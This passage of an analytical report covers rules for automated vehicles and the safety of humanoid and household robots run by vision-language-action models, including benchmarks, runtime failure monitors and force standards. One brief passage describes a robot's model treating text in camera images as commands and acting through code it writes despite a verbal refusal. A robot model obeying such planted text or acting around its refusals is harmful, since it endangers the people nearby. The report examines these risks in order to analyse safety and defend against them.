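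Its argument about capacity is stronger. It claims that no jurisdiction can yet assess safety cases in the depth that the draft expects. It offers no figures, but if the claim is true, approvals will be either slow or superficial. A superficial approval under Regulation 185 would affect many countries, since they recognise each other's approvals. Switzerland asked whether the competence requirements also applied to authorities that receive an approval, and the UK answered that they applied only to the authority that grants it. A manufacturer could therefore look for the least demanding authority, and the other countries would depend heavily on that authority's work.

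American companies also fear that safety cases will become evidence in lawsuits. The trade body asks for protection against the use of internal safety analyses as admissions. Limited protection might encourage engineers to write down the doubts that a good safety case needs to include, but broad protection could let a company hide that it had recorded a danger and ignored it.

Supporters consider the rules' neutrality about technology a strength. In the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), Siddartha Khastgir, whose group's research contributed to the regulation, argues that uniform requirements will prevent fragmented national approaches. AAMVA (2026), which represents American motor vehicle administrators, also prefers rules about what a system must accomplish to rules about its design. Design rules become outdated quickly, as a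 regulation written for Waymo's earlier collection of specialised models would have when the company merged them. A regulation that required lidar would have legally settled Waymo's dispute with Tesla over the sensor.

The rules don't require manufacturers to build in a particular safeguard against common-cause failures, so much depends on whether the assessor looks for them. A rule could require such a safeguard without choosing a technology, for example by making the manufacturer disable each sensor, computer and power supply in turn and show that no single fault defeats both the driving system and its fallback.

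Single-network designs may need more specific rules. In October 2026, Japan proposed examining these designs because their decisions are hard to inspect and reproduce, and investigators may struggle to find the cause of an accident. Japan suggested first identifying the problems, then discussing possible requirements, and then amending the text.

The UK has also asked whether a supplier could obtain approval for an automated driving system as a separate unit and then sell it to several car makers. This would avoid repeating the assessment for every model. But a system's safety also depends on the car's brakes and sensor placement, and Uber's system in Tempe had to switch off the Volvo's own emergency brake. The UK paper therefore suggests sharing the requirements for safety management but still validating the system in each vehicle.

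A new working group will take up these questions. It first meets on 7 December 2026 and has until January 2029 to deliver its proposals. The motoring federation FIA therefore describes the rules as a beginning rather than "the definitive validation of this technology" in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026).

### Reports from the road

After approval, the manufacturer must notify the authority promptly of critical occurrences, send short-term reports on critical and significant ones, and report periodically on broader trends. The draft's thresholds include an injury that needs "medical attention" and a vehicle that needs towing. Industry objects that a plaster from a pharmacy could count as medical attention, and that a robotaxi may need a tow after a minor scrape that damages a sensor. The thresholds could also miss important events, since illegally passing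 a school bus usually injures nobody and leaves the car intact. The authority would have to learn of such violations from the periodic reports.

Consumer Reports wants every report to state whether the vehicle was outside its operational design domain, whether part of the system failed, whether a fallback began and whether a remote operator was involved. These details would help engineers identify the component at fault. It also wants companies to report the distance driven in automated mode so regulators can calculate crash rates.

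Regulators want indicators that warn of danger before anyone gets hurt. The European Commission has tested possible indicators on SHRP2, a set of recordings of human driving that includes 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The best reported indicator, distance to the vehicle ahead, ranked a random crash as more dangerous than a random piece of normal driving about 88% of the time (a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

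Most of the threshold's warnings would be false, because crashes are rare. Suppose it catches 80% of crashes and wrongly flags 20% of normal driving. In a million stretches of driving, ten of which end in a crash, it would give eight correct warnings and about 200,000 false ones. An authority couldn't investigate each warning, but a sudden rise in warnings across a fleet after a software update would be worth examining. It is uncertain whether the signs that precede human drivers' crashes also precede crashes by automated vehicles.

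The Commission's proposed amendments of October 2026 include an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The UK has suggested considering requirements for what a vehicle does when expected remote support doesn't arrive. Both proposals would apply to events like San Francisco's power cut.

### The United States and China

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and NHTSA can investigate defects and order recalls afterwards. The law requires these standards to be objective and to concern the vehicle's performance. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation argues that a safety case, as a document, can't meet those requirements, but that NHTSA could require one through a separate regulation and audit it. This seems workable, although Consumer Reports' worry about self-attestation would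 remain unless the audits examined the safety case's argument.

According to Inside Global Tech, the United States had no federal safety rule for automated driving systems as of May 2026. NHTSA has since opened a consultation on voluntary guidance, with possible chapters on safety cases, safety management, remote assistance and behaviour after a crash. Comments are open until 31 July 2027, so a final version is unlikely before then. A company such as Waymo can choose to write a safety case, but the guidance would not require its competitors to do so.

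Most of NHTSA's other work removes obstacles for unusual vehicles or collects data. NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research* (2025) examined how 81 federal standards apply to new designs, especially those with automated driving systems. A standard that refers to a driver's controls, for example, is hard to apply to a car without a steering wheel. The UN forum dealt with similar problems by amending about 90 of its older regulations in June 2026.

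American manufacturers can also apply for exemptions. AAMVA's *2026 Federal Rules & Regulation* (2026) lists a notice granting the robotaxi company Zoox a temporary exemption from parts of several standards. NHTSA has also asked for comments on interim guidance for exemptions that allow commercial deployment. Consumer Reports wants such exemptions to be limited and transparent, and warns against accepting a claim of "overall safety" in place of compliance with enforceable standards.

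NHTSA is also seeking to reinstate its crash-reporting requirements in modified form (*Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems (ADS)*, 2026). States retain considerable power through their own permits, which California used to take Cruise's driverless cars off the road. In a Consumer Reports survey, 52% of US adults wanted their local government to keep its power over automated vehicles, and 21% did not.

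China is preparing a more detailed national regulation. Its delegate told a UN working group in January 2026 that this regulation builds on the draft GTR and adds provisions to suit China's regulatory system. The extra detail could make the requirements easier to check, especially if it includes limits or test procedures that the UN text leaves to the manufacturer. But it would also reduce the benefit of common rules, because a company with an approval under Regulation 185 might have to produce further evidence, or change the vehicle, before selling it in China.

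## Robots run by general-purpose AI models

The UN rules apply to machines that only drive, whereas people can ask a robot run by a vision-language-action model to do almost anything. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes how Apptronik's humanoid robot Apollo 2 followed the instruction "put the watering can into the green bin in the bottom shelf". It walked to a table, picked up the can, took a few steps to the shelves and put the can in the bin. The same Google DeepMind model also controls a two-armed robot that packs objects tightly.

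This flexibility makes it much harder to define an operational design domain. A robotaxi company can list roads, speeds and weather. The maker of a home robot would also have to list the objects and tools the robot may handle, how close people may come and what kinds of contact are acceptable. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, consider labels such as "indoor operation" too broad, because tests with one gripper or payload don't show that the robot is safe with another.

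A car should almost never touch a person, but a robot that helps someone out of a chair has to, so the robot's monitor can't treat every touch as a fault. Whether a movement is dangerous can also depend on what the robot is holding, such as a full kettle.

Instructions can also come from the wrong source. A model that reads text in its camera images might treat a note on the fridge as a command. Yang, Chen and colleagues recommend keeping the rules about what a robot may do separate from such text. They also point out that a verbal refusal doesn't prevent an action if the model can still start it another way, such as through code it writes.

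### When stopping makes the robot fall

A stationary robot arm can usually freeze safely when something goes wrong. Yang, Chen and colleagues list cases in which freezing is dangerous, such as when a robot is balancing, carrying a person or holding something hot. An arm that has pinned someone's hand against a table also shouldn't freeze, because it would keep pressing.

A rough calculation shows how little time a balancing robot has. Take a 70 kg humanoid with its centre of mass h = 0.9 m above the floor, and treat it as a weight on top of a rigid pole. If its motors lose power while it is leaning slightly, by an angle θ₀, the lean grows approximately as

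θ(t) = θ₀ × cosh(t/τ), where τ = √(h/g) = √(0.9/9.8) ≈ 0.3 s.

A lean of 2° becomes 30° in about one second. If the centre of mass then drops by 0.75 m, the fall releases about 70 × 9.8 × 0.75 ≈ 510 joules for a 70 kg robot, slightly more than a 10 kg sack dropped from 5 m. A real robot's joints slow the fall, but the robot may also be walking when the power fails, which leaves less time.

Suppose a humanoid robot needs two seconds to crouch and sit down safely. Emergency stops on industrial machines either cut the power immediately or bring the machine to a controlled halt before cutting it. This robot needs the second kind, so its battery, motors, joint sensors and balance software must all keep working for those two seconds after someone presses the button. If it uses the same balance software for walking and sitting down, one bug can make both fail. The runtime assurance used in aircraft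 relies on a simple backup controller, which a falling humanoid doesn't have.

Designers can avoid most of this by giving the robot a wide, heavy base on wheels, which seems the better choice for a home without stairs. If the robot needs legs, people should stay at least the robot's height away from it while it walks, which is hard in a kitchen.

### Four layers for one household task

The framework by Yang, Chen and colleagues comes from four universities in mainland China and Hong Kong and from SparkLab, a research group at the company Xspark AI. It defines trustworthiness as "sustained safe success", meaning that a robot reliably completes its tasks while the risk stays within acceptable limits. Four layers share responsibility for this. The layers are functions that may overlap in the software.

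Suppose a humanoid is clearing the table after lunch. On the table are plates, a mug of hot coffee and a sharp knife. A four-year-old comes in and asks the robot for the knife to cut an apple. The layers would have these tasks:

| Layer | Responsibility | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Propose actions and state their preconditions and uncertainty | Recognise the knife and the child; propose putting the knife in its drawer; ask an adult if the request is unclear |
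| System | Carry out permitted actions safely and contain faults | Limit speed and force; keep the robot upright; keep hold of the knife if the network connection fails |
| Evidence | Establish which claims about the whole robot the tests support | Stage lunches with child-sized dummies, different knives and deliberate faults |
| Deployment | Keep those claims valid while the robot is in use | Forbid knife handling when a child is in the room; record near misses; repeat tests after a software update or a change of gripper |

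Yang, Chen and colleagues want the protection against excessive force and collisions to be independent of the model that plans the task, and impossible for that model to override. A test team can check this architectural requirement by having the planner command a dangerous speed. But the protection has no information about whether the task itself makes sense, so it would not prevent a robot from handing a knife to a child slowly and gently.

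The framework also separates success from safety. If the robot clears the table but leaves the knife within the child's reach, that is an "unsafe success". If it puts the knife down in a safe place and gives up, that is a "safe failure". The main measure is

safe-success rate = tasks completed without an unacceptable violation / all trials.

This rate can mislead on its own. Suppose one robot clears 900 of 1,000 tables safely, gives up safely on 98 and does something dangerous on two. Another clears 940 safely, gives up safely on ten and does something dangerous on 50. The second has the higher rate, 94% against 90%, but is 25 times as likely to do something dangerous. Yang, Chen and colleagues therefore want developers to also report each outcome separately, how severe the violations were and how many times a person had to intervene.

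### Levels from T0 to T5

The framework grades the strength of the case for trusting a robot with a particular job. The right-hand column applies the levels to the lunch table:

| Level | What the evidence supports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | No claim about safe deployment | A video shows the robot clearing a table, but not how often it failed |
| T1, constrained | Narrow, largely predefined behaviour within physical limits, under constant supervision | It moves plastic plates between two fixed places |
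| T2, partial | A choice of limited skills, with monitoring and a person ready to help | It grasps and stacks different plates while an adult watches |
| T3, conditional | A complete task under specified conditions, including recognising when those conditions no longer hold | It clears approved objects in an approved kitchen and asks for help in time |
| T4, high | Several tasks, and safe handling of foreseeable failures without immediate human help | It loses its planning model while holding the knife and puts the knife away |
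| T5, sustained | A claim that remains valid through controlled changes | The maker updates the software and checks which earlier evidence still applies |

A robot's level can't exceed that of its weakest safety-critical dimension, whether that is capability, safety, engineering, evidence or governance. The level applies only to a specific task, environment and version of the robot, so the same machine could reach T3 for plastic plates and remain at T0 for knives. It can also drop a level if its evidence goes out of date or its monitoring stops working.

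The framework leaves numerical limits to standards for each field. A T3 robot has to ask for help before it can no longer continue safely, but the framework doesn't limit how often it may ask too late. One company could claim T3 after 50 staged lunches and another after 50,000, so a buyer would learn little from the label without the test results. Leaving the limits to field standards is still reasonable, because Yang, Chen and colleagues describe the levels as an analytical tool and not as a certification scheme.

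Existing benchmarks can supply only some of the missing numbers. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) notes that results from IS-Bench, which tests safety in household tasks, depend on its task list and simulator. The paper also recommends weighing the benefit of asking for help against the response time and the burden on people. A robot that asks an adult about every piece of cutlery may be safe, but the adult could clear the table faster alone.

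### A planner above the robot's motor control

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, released on 30 July 2026, divides the work between models. The planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2, processes video, talks to people and breaks a task into steps. It then calls a vision-language-action model as a tool to move the robot. A third model does the motor control on the robot itself, without a network connection. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) explains that developers can also connect the planner to other tools, such as a navigation program.

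These models run on top of conventional safety controls. When Google DeepMind (2025) introduced the first version, it described safety layers ranging from motor control to semantic understanding (what objects and actions mean for people). The lower layers avoid collisions, limit contact forces and keep the robot stable. The planner handles problems those layers can't detect, such as a request to hand a child something dangerous.

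In this design, the planner's calls are easier to inspect than motor commands, so a separate checker could reject a call to pick up a knife while a child is in the room. But the calls don't fully determine what the robot does. The motor model could respond to a harmless call to pick up an apple by picking up the knife beside it, so the robot also needs a check on what is in its hand.

Such mistakes are likely to be common for now. Apollo 2 picked objects up from a table in 68.4% of attempts and from the floor in 45.7%, according to figures from Google DeepMind's launch page reproduced in *Gemini Robotics 2* (Utomo, 2026). If ten items are on the table and the attempts are independent, the robot has only about a 2% chance of picking them all up without a failed attempt, so the designers have to make sure that a failed grasp doesn't hurt anyone.

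The planner can also stop the robot when people approach. Hansen and Xu report that it successfully halted a humanoid when a person was nearby and resumed work only when the area was clear. This is useful, but it can't replace an ordinary safety scanner. According to Utomo, the live connection to the planner accepts at most one image per second. Machine-safety engineers commonly assume that people walk at 1.6 m/s. The table shows how far a person would get before an arm stopped, if stopping takes 0.3 seconds:

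| Detection | Longest wait for a reading | Processing | Stopping | Distance the person walks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety scanner | 0.05 s | 0.05 s | 0.3 s | 0.6 m |
| Planner with one image per second | 1 s | 0.5 s | 0.3 s | 2.9 m |

The processing times are assumptions, but the person can walk 1.6 m during the wait for the next image alone. A planner that triggers a stop only when someone comes within a metre could act too late.

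Google DeepMind doesn't present the planner as a certified safety device. Its page on version 1.5, *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, compares the semantic, physical and operational safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that another slice may cover. The page also says that stopping for people is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The newer model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), warns against using the models for safety-critical work, including in areas where safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. On a cautious reading, that rules out carrying knives and hot coffee around a child.

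### Testing whether a model recognises danger

*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar et al., 2025) argued that robot safety research had mostly been about avoiding collisions and other hazards close to the robot. It introduced the ASIMOV benchmark to test whether models also understand dangerous situations and requests. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov et al., 2025) introduced a second version, ASIMOV-2.0.

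The first part has 319 written scenarios that a model generated from injury reports by about 100 US hospitals. In one, a three-year-old has put one of his grandmother's pills in his mouth. The model under test has to identify the likely injury and judge whether a proposed action, such as telling the grandmother, would reduce the risk. The second part has 287 generated videos in which a situation may become dangerous. In the third part, the model receives an image and a physical limit, such as a maximum load of 10 kg per arm, and points to the objects the robot may handle.

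Jindal and colleagues published these results in September 2025:

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Which injury is most likely in a written scenario? | 92.3% correct on average for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 |
| What effect would the action have on the risk? | 74% correct for the top models |
| When is the last moment to prevent the injury in a video? | Gemini 2.5 Pro was within half a second in 56% of videos |
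| Which objects may the robot handle? | Models broke the stated limit in 38.6% to 75% of cases |

The models recognised dangers in text much better than they judged actions or applied the limits of a particular robot's body. Smaller, faster models generally did worse, which is a problem because a robot often can't wait for a large one to respond. But after training on just 200 additional images with such limits, a robotics model broke the limits less often than any of the major models, with no significant loss of accuracy in pointing.

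Current models do far better. According to Utomo's copy of Google DeepMind's chart, ER 2 scores 97.9% on following safety instructions and 93.0% on detecting people within a metre. Its predecessor, released in April 2026, scored 47.2% and 51.1%. Anthropic's Opus 5, a general-purpose model, scored 95.9% and 77.1%. These are Google DeepMind's own tests, and they may not use the same items as ASIMOV-2.0.

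A single accuracy percentage for detecting people also doesn't distinguish missed people from false alarms. Suppose 500 of 1,000 test images show someone within a metre, and the model gets 70 images wrong. If all 70 errors are missed people, the model overlooks someone in 14% of those 500 images, but if all are false alarms, it overlooks nobody and the robot only stops too often.

Five people labeled each scenario or video in ASIMOV-2.0, which excludes scenarios on which the raters disagreed too much. This makes the scores more reliable, but it probably also removes the cases that families would argue about, such as whether a nine-year-old may have a vegetable peeler.

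The newest benchmark in the series, ASIMOV-Agentic, is closer to what a robot has to do. It tests whether the planner refuses unsafe tool calls, predicts when a task is impossible and asks for human help when uncertain. Parada's launch article includes no scores for it.

### Detectors that predict a robot's failures

Several research groups have built runtime monitors for vision-language-action models. They mostly try to predict whether the robot is about to fail at its task, so that it can stop, try again or ask for help. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) gives a clear definition of the problem. The monitor calculates a score s from everything the robot has seen and done so far, and raises an alarm the first time the score exceeds a threshold δ:

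detection time = the earliest t at which s(t) > δ.

The false-alarm rate is the share of successful runs in which the monitor raises an alarm. Lowering the threshold gives earlier warnings but more false alarms, as with the drone and the wall.

*VLA-FAIL* (2026) describes a failure detector that needs no examples of failure. It checks whether the model's internal state is unlike those it had with its training data, and whether the model's plans disagree. The model plans a short series of movements and then plans again before finishing them, so the two plans overlap. If one plan moves the hand left and the other moves it right at the same moment, something may be wrong.

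*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) instead trains a failure detector on recorded runs that people have labelled only as successes or failures. The detector has to learn which movements led to the failure. The researchers tested it with three robot models in two simulated environments and on a real robot, including on tasks it hadn't seen. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures it catches and the share of successes it doesn't flag, was up to 11.7% better than that of the best comparable classifier.

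As with the drone, false alarms can outnumber correct ones when failures are rare, and balanced accuracy doesn't show this. Suppose a detector catches 80% of failures and raises false alarms on 10% of successes. If the robot fails at one task in ten, about half the alarms are correct. If the robot improves and fails at only one in 100, the same detector raises about twelve false alarms for each correct one, so it would have to be more accurate to keep half its alarms correct.

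*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) presents VLA-TuG, a small detector that reads a robot model's internal layers to predict failures on unfamiliar tasks. Its developers labelled 3,180 episodes of robots handling objects and trained the detector on the period just before each failure. At the same false-alarm rate, it improved early detection by up to 30% over the best learned alternative. It also predicts the type of failure, which could help the robot choose a response.

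VLA-TuG also sets upper limits on its own rates of missed failures and false alarms. On unseen tasks, these limits held in up to 86% of runs, compared with at most 21% for other methods. This improvement matters especially for robots with open-ended instructions, which will constantly meet new tasks. But even in the best case, the limits failed in 14% of runs, so a safety case couldn't treat them as guaranteed.

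Average warning times can also mislead. The average detection time used for Progress Probes includes only the failures that the monitor detects. A monitor that catches only three obvious failures, each after two seconds, therefore looks faster than one that catches those three just as early and six harder ones after eight seconds. Detection time is also measured from the start of the task, whereas a designer needs to know how much time remains before someone could get hurt. For example, the humanoid that takes two seconds to sit down cannot do so in time if the warning comes one second before it loses its balance.

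These detectors share two weaknesses in the knife case. First, VLA-TuG and the Progress Probes get their information from inside the model they monitor. If the model hasn't detected the child, the detector probably can't either, which would be a common-cause failure. Second, a detector trained to predict whether the robot will complete its task has no basis for flagging an unsafe success. If someone tells the robot to give the knife to the child and it does so smoothly, its plans are consistent with each other and the task succeeds.

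### Limits on force

Engineers have much firmer rules for how hard a robot may press on someone. The main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, appeared in a new edition in 2025. Its first part covers the robot, and its second covers the complete installation, including the tool in the robot's hand. The second part now incorporates the guidance on contact between people and robots from ISO/TS 15066 (2016).

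That guidance gives force and pressure limits for different parts of the body. A robot may press on the chest or hand with at most 140 newtons (N), roughly the weight of 14 kg, and on the face with at most 65 N. For a brief impact on the chest or hand, the limit doubles. Engineers can convert such a limit into a maximum speed by treating the body part as a spring:

v = F / √(μk), with 1/μ = 1/m₁ + 1/m₂.

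F is the force limit, k is the stiffness of the body part, and m₁ and m₂ are the effective masses of the body part and the robot. The guidance suggests 40 kg and 25,000 N/m for the chest. For a robot arm with an effective mass of 7 kg, μ is about 6 kg, so the arm may move at up to

280 / √(6 × 25,000) ≈ 0.7 m/s.

A test team can then drive the arm into a force sensor as stiff as a human chest and measure the force. The requirement applies whatever model controls the arm, and a simple speed limiter can enforce it.

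These limits come from research on healthy adults at work, so they don't show what is safe for a four-year-old or a frail ninety-year-old. Which limit applies also depends on what the robot is holding. A knife edge 3 cm long and 0.05 mm wide has an area of 0.015 cm². Pressing it against a hand with only 10 N produces about 670 N/cm², more than twice the highest pressure limit for a hand. The robot would cut someone while staying far below the force limit. To apply the right limit, the system has to detect that the robot is holding a knife and which way the blade points.

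### A rule about knives

"Do not hand a knife to a child" is easier for a parent to understand than a limit in newtons, but there is no accepted test for it. The comparison shows what is missing:

| | Pressing on a chest | Handing a knife to a child |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a violation | A force or pressure above the limit | Unclear: leaving the knife within reach might count, and so might handing over scissors |
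| Who is protected | Adults at work | Children, but the robot has to estimate their age |
| How to measure it | A force sensor | Dummies, actors or images, with people judging the result |
| Which cases to test | The positions and speeds that produce the greatest force | A practically unlimited mix of objects, requests and rooms |
| Pass mark | A number for each part of the body | None |

Engineers also rate the reliability of conventional safety functions, using standards such as IEC 61508 and ISO 13849-1. Jindal and colleagues hope that better models will eventually help robots meet these two standards. Under ISO 13849-1, a safety function at performance level d, a common requirement for industrial robots, must fail dangerously less than once in a million hours. ER 2 scored 97.9% on following safety instructions, so it failed to follow 2.1% of them. If a robot received one safety instruction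 an hour and failed at that rate, it would fail about 20,000 times as often as level d permits. Even a far better score would leave a large gap, although the comparison is crude because benchmark questions are often harder than ordinary situations and most mistakes hurt nobody.

A designer can close part of this gap by replacing the rule with a stricter and simpler one. The new rule could allow the robot to release a sharp object only in the knife drawer or the dishwasher. A separate component would lock the gripper everywhere else, and it wouldn't have to recognise a child or interpret a request. It would still have to recognise the knife, but the maker could help by supplying knives with electronic tags and forbidding the robot to pick up any others. The robot couldn't then pass a knife to an adult cook, but that limitation is probably worth accepting for a first generation of home robots.

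### Standards and laws for robots that balance and learn

ISO 10218 covers industrial robots, so a robot in a kitchen is outside its scope. ISO 13482 covers personal care robots. Neither standard was written for general-purpose humanoids, and many of the usual protective measures assume that a robot is safe once it has stopped.

ISO has therefore been developing ISO 25785-1 for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright, whether they have legs or wheels. To be useful, the standard will have to replace "stop" with a requirement that a laboratory can measure. It could set a maximum time for reaching a stable posture, or require the maker to state how far away people must stand to be clear of a falling robot. It should also specify which parts have to keep working during the descent. Because the project is about industrial robots, a home humanoid would need further rules,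 especially to protect children and pets.

The EU's Machinery Regulation, due to replace a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027, is more explicit about learning systems. Machines with "self-evolving behaviour" and some autonomy must not act beyond their "defined task and movement space", and people must be able to correct them at all times. Software that performs safety functions must allow data about its safety-related decisions to be recorded, and the manufacturer must keep that data for a year.

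The phrase "defined task" fits a welding robot well but is much harder to apply to a robot marketed as able to carry out almost any request. A maker could define the task as "household work", which would exclude hardly anything, or list every permitted combination of object and action, which would make the robot far less useful. Defining the task by skills might work better, such as carrying objects of up to 2 kg that aren't hot or sharp. The regulation also excludes some household appliances that other EU laws cover, so a maker may first have to establish whether its robot counts as a machine.

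An independent body has to assess safety components that use self-evolving machine learning to perform their safety function. It is debatable whether this includes a model that stops learning before the robot goes on sale. A maker may be able to avoid the question by giving all the official safety functions to conventional parts, such as a scanner and a force limiter. This is a good way to protect people from collisions, but the model that decides whether to hand someone a knife would then have no official safety function, and the independent body might never examine it. The Commission still has to add AI safeguards to the regulation, and if they cover only safety components, they could exclude this model too.
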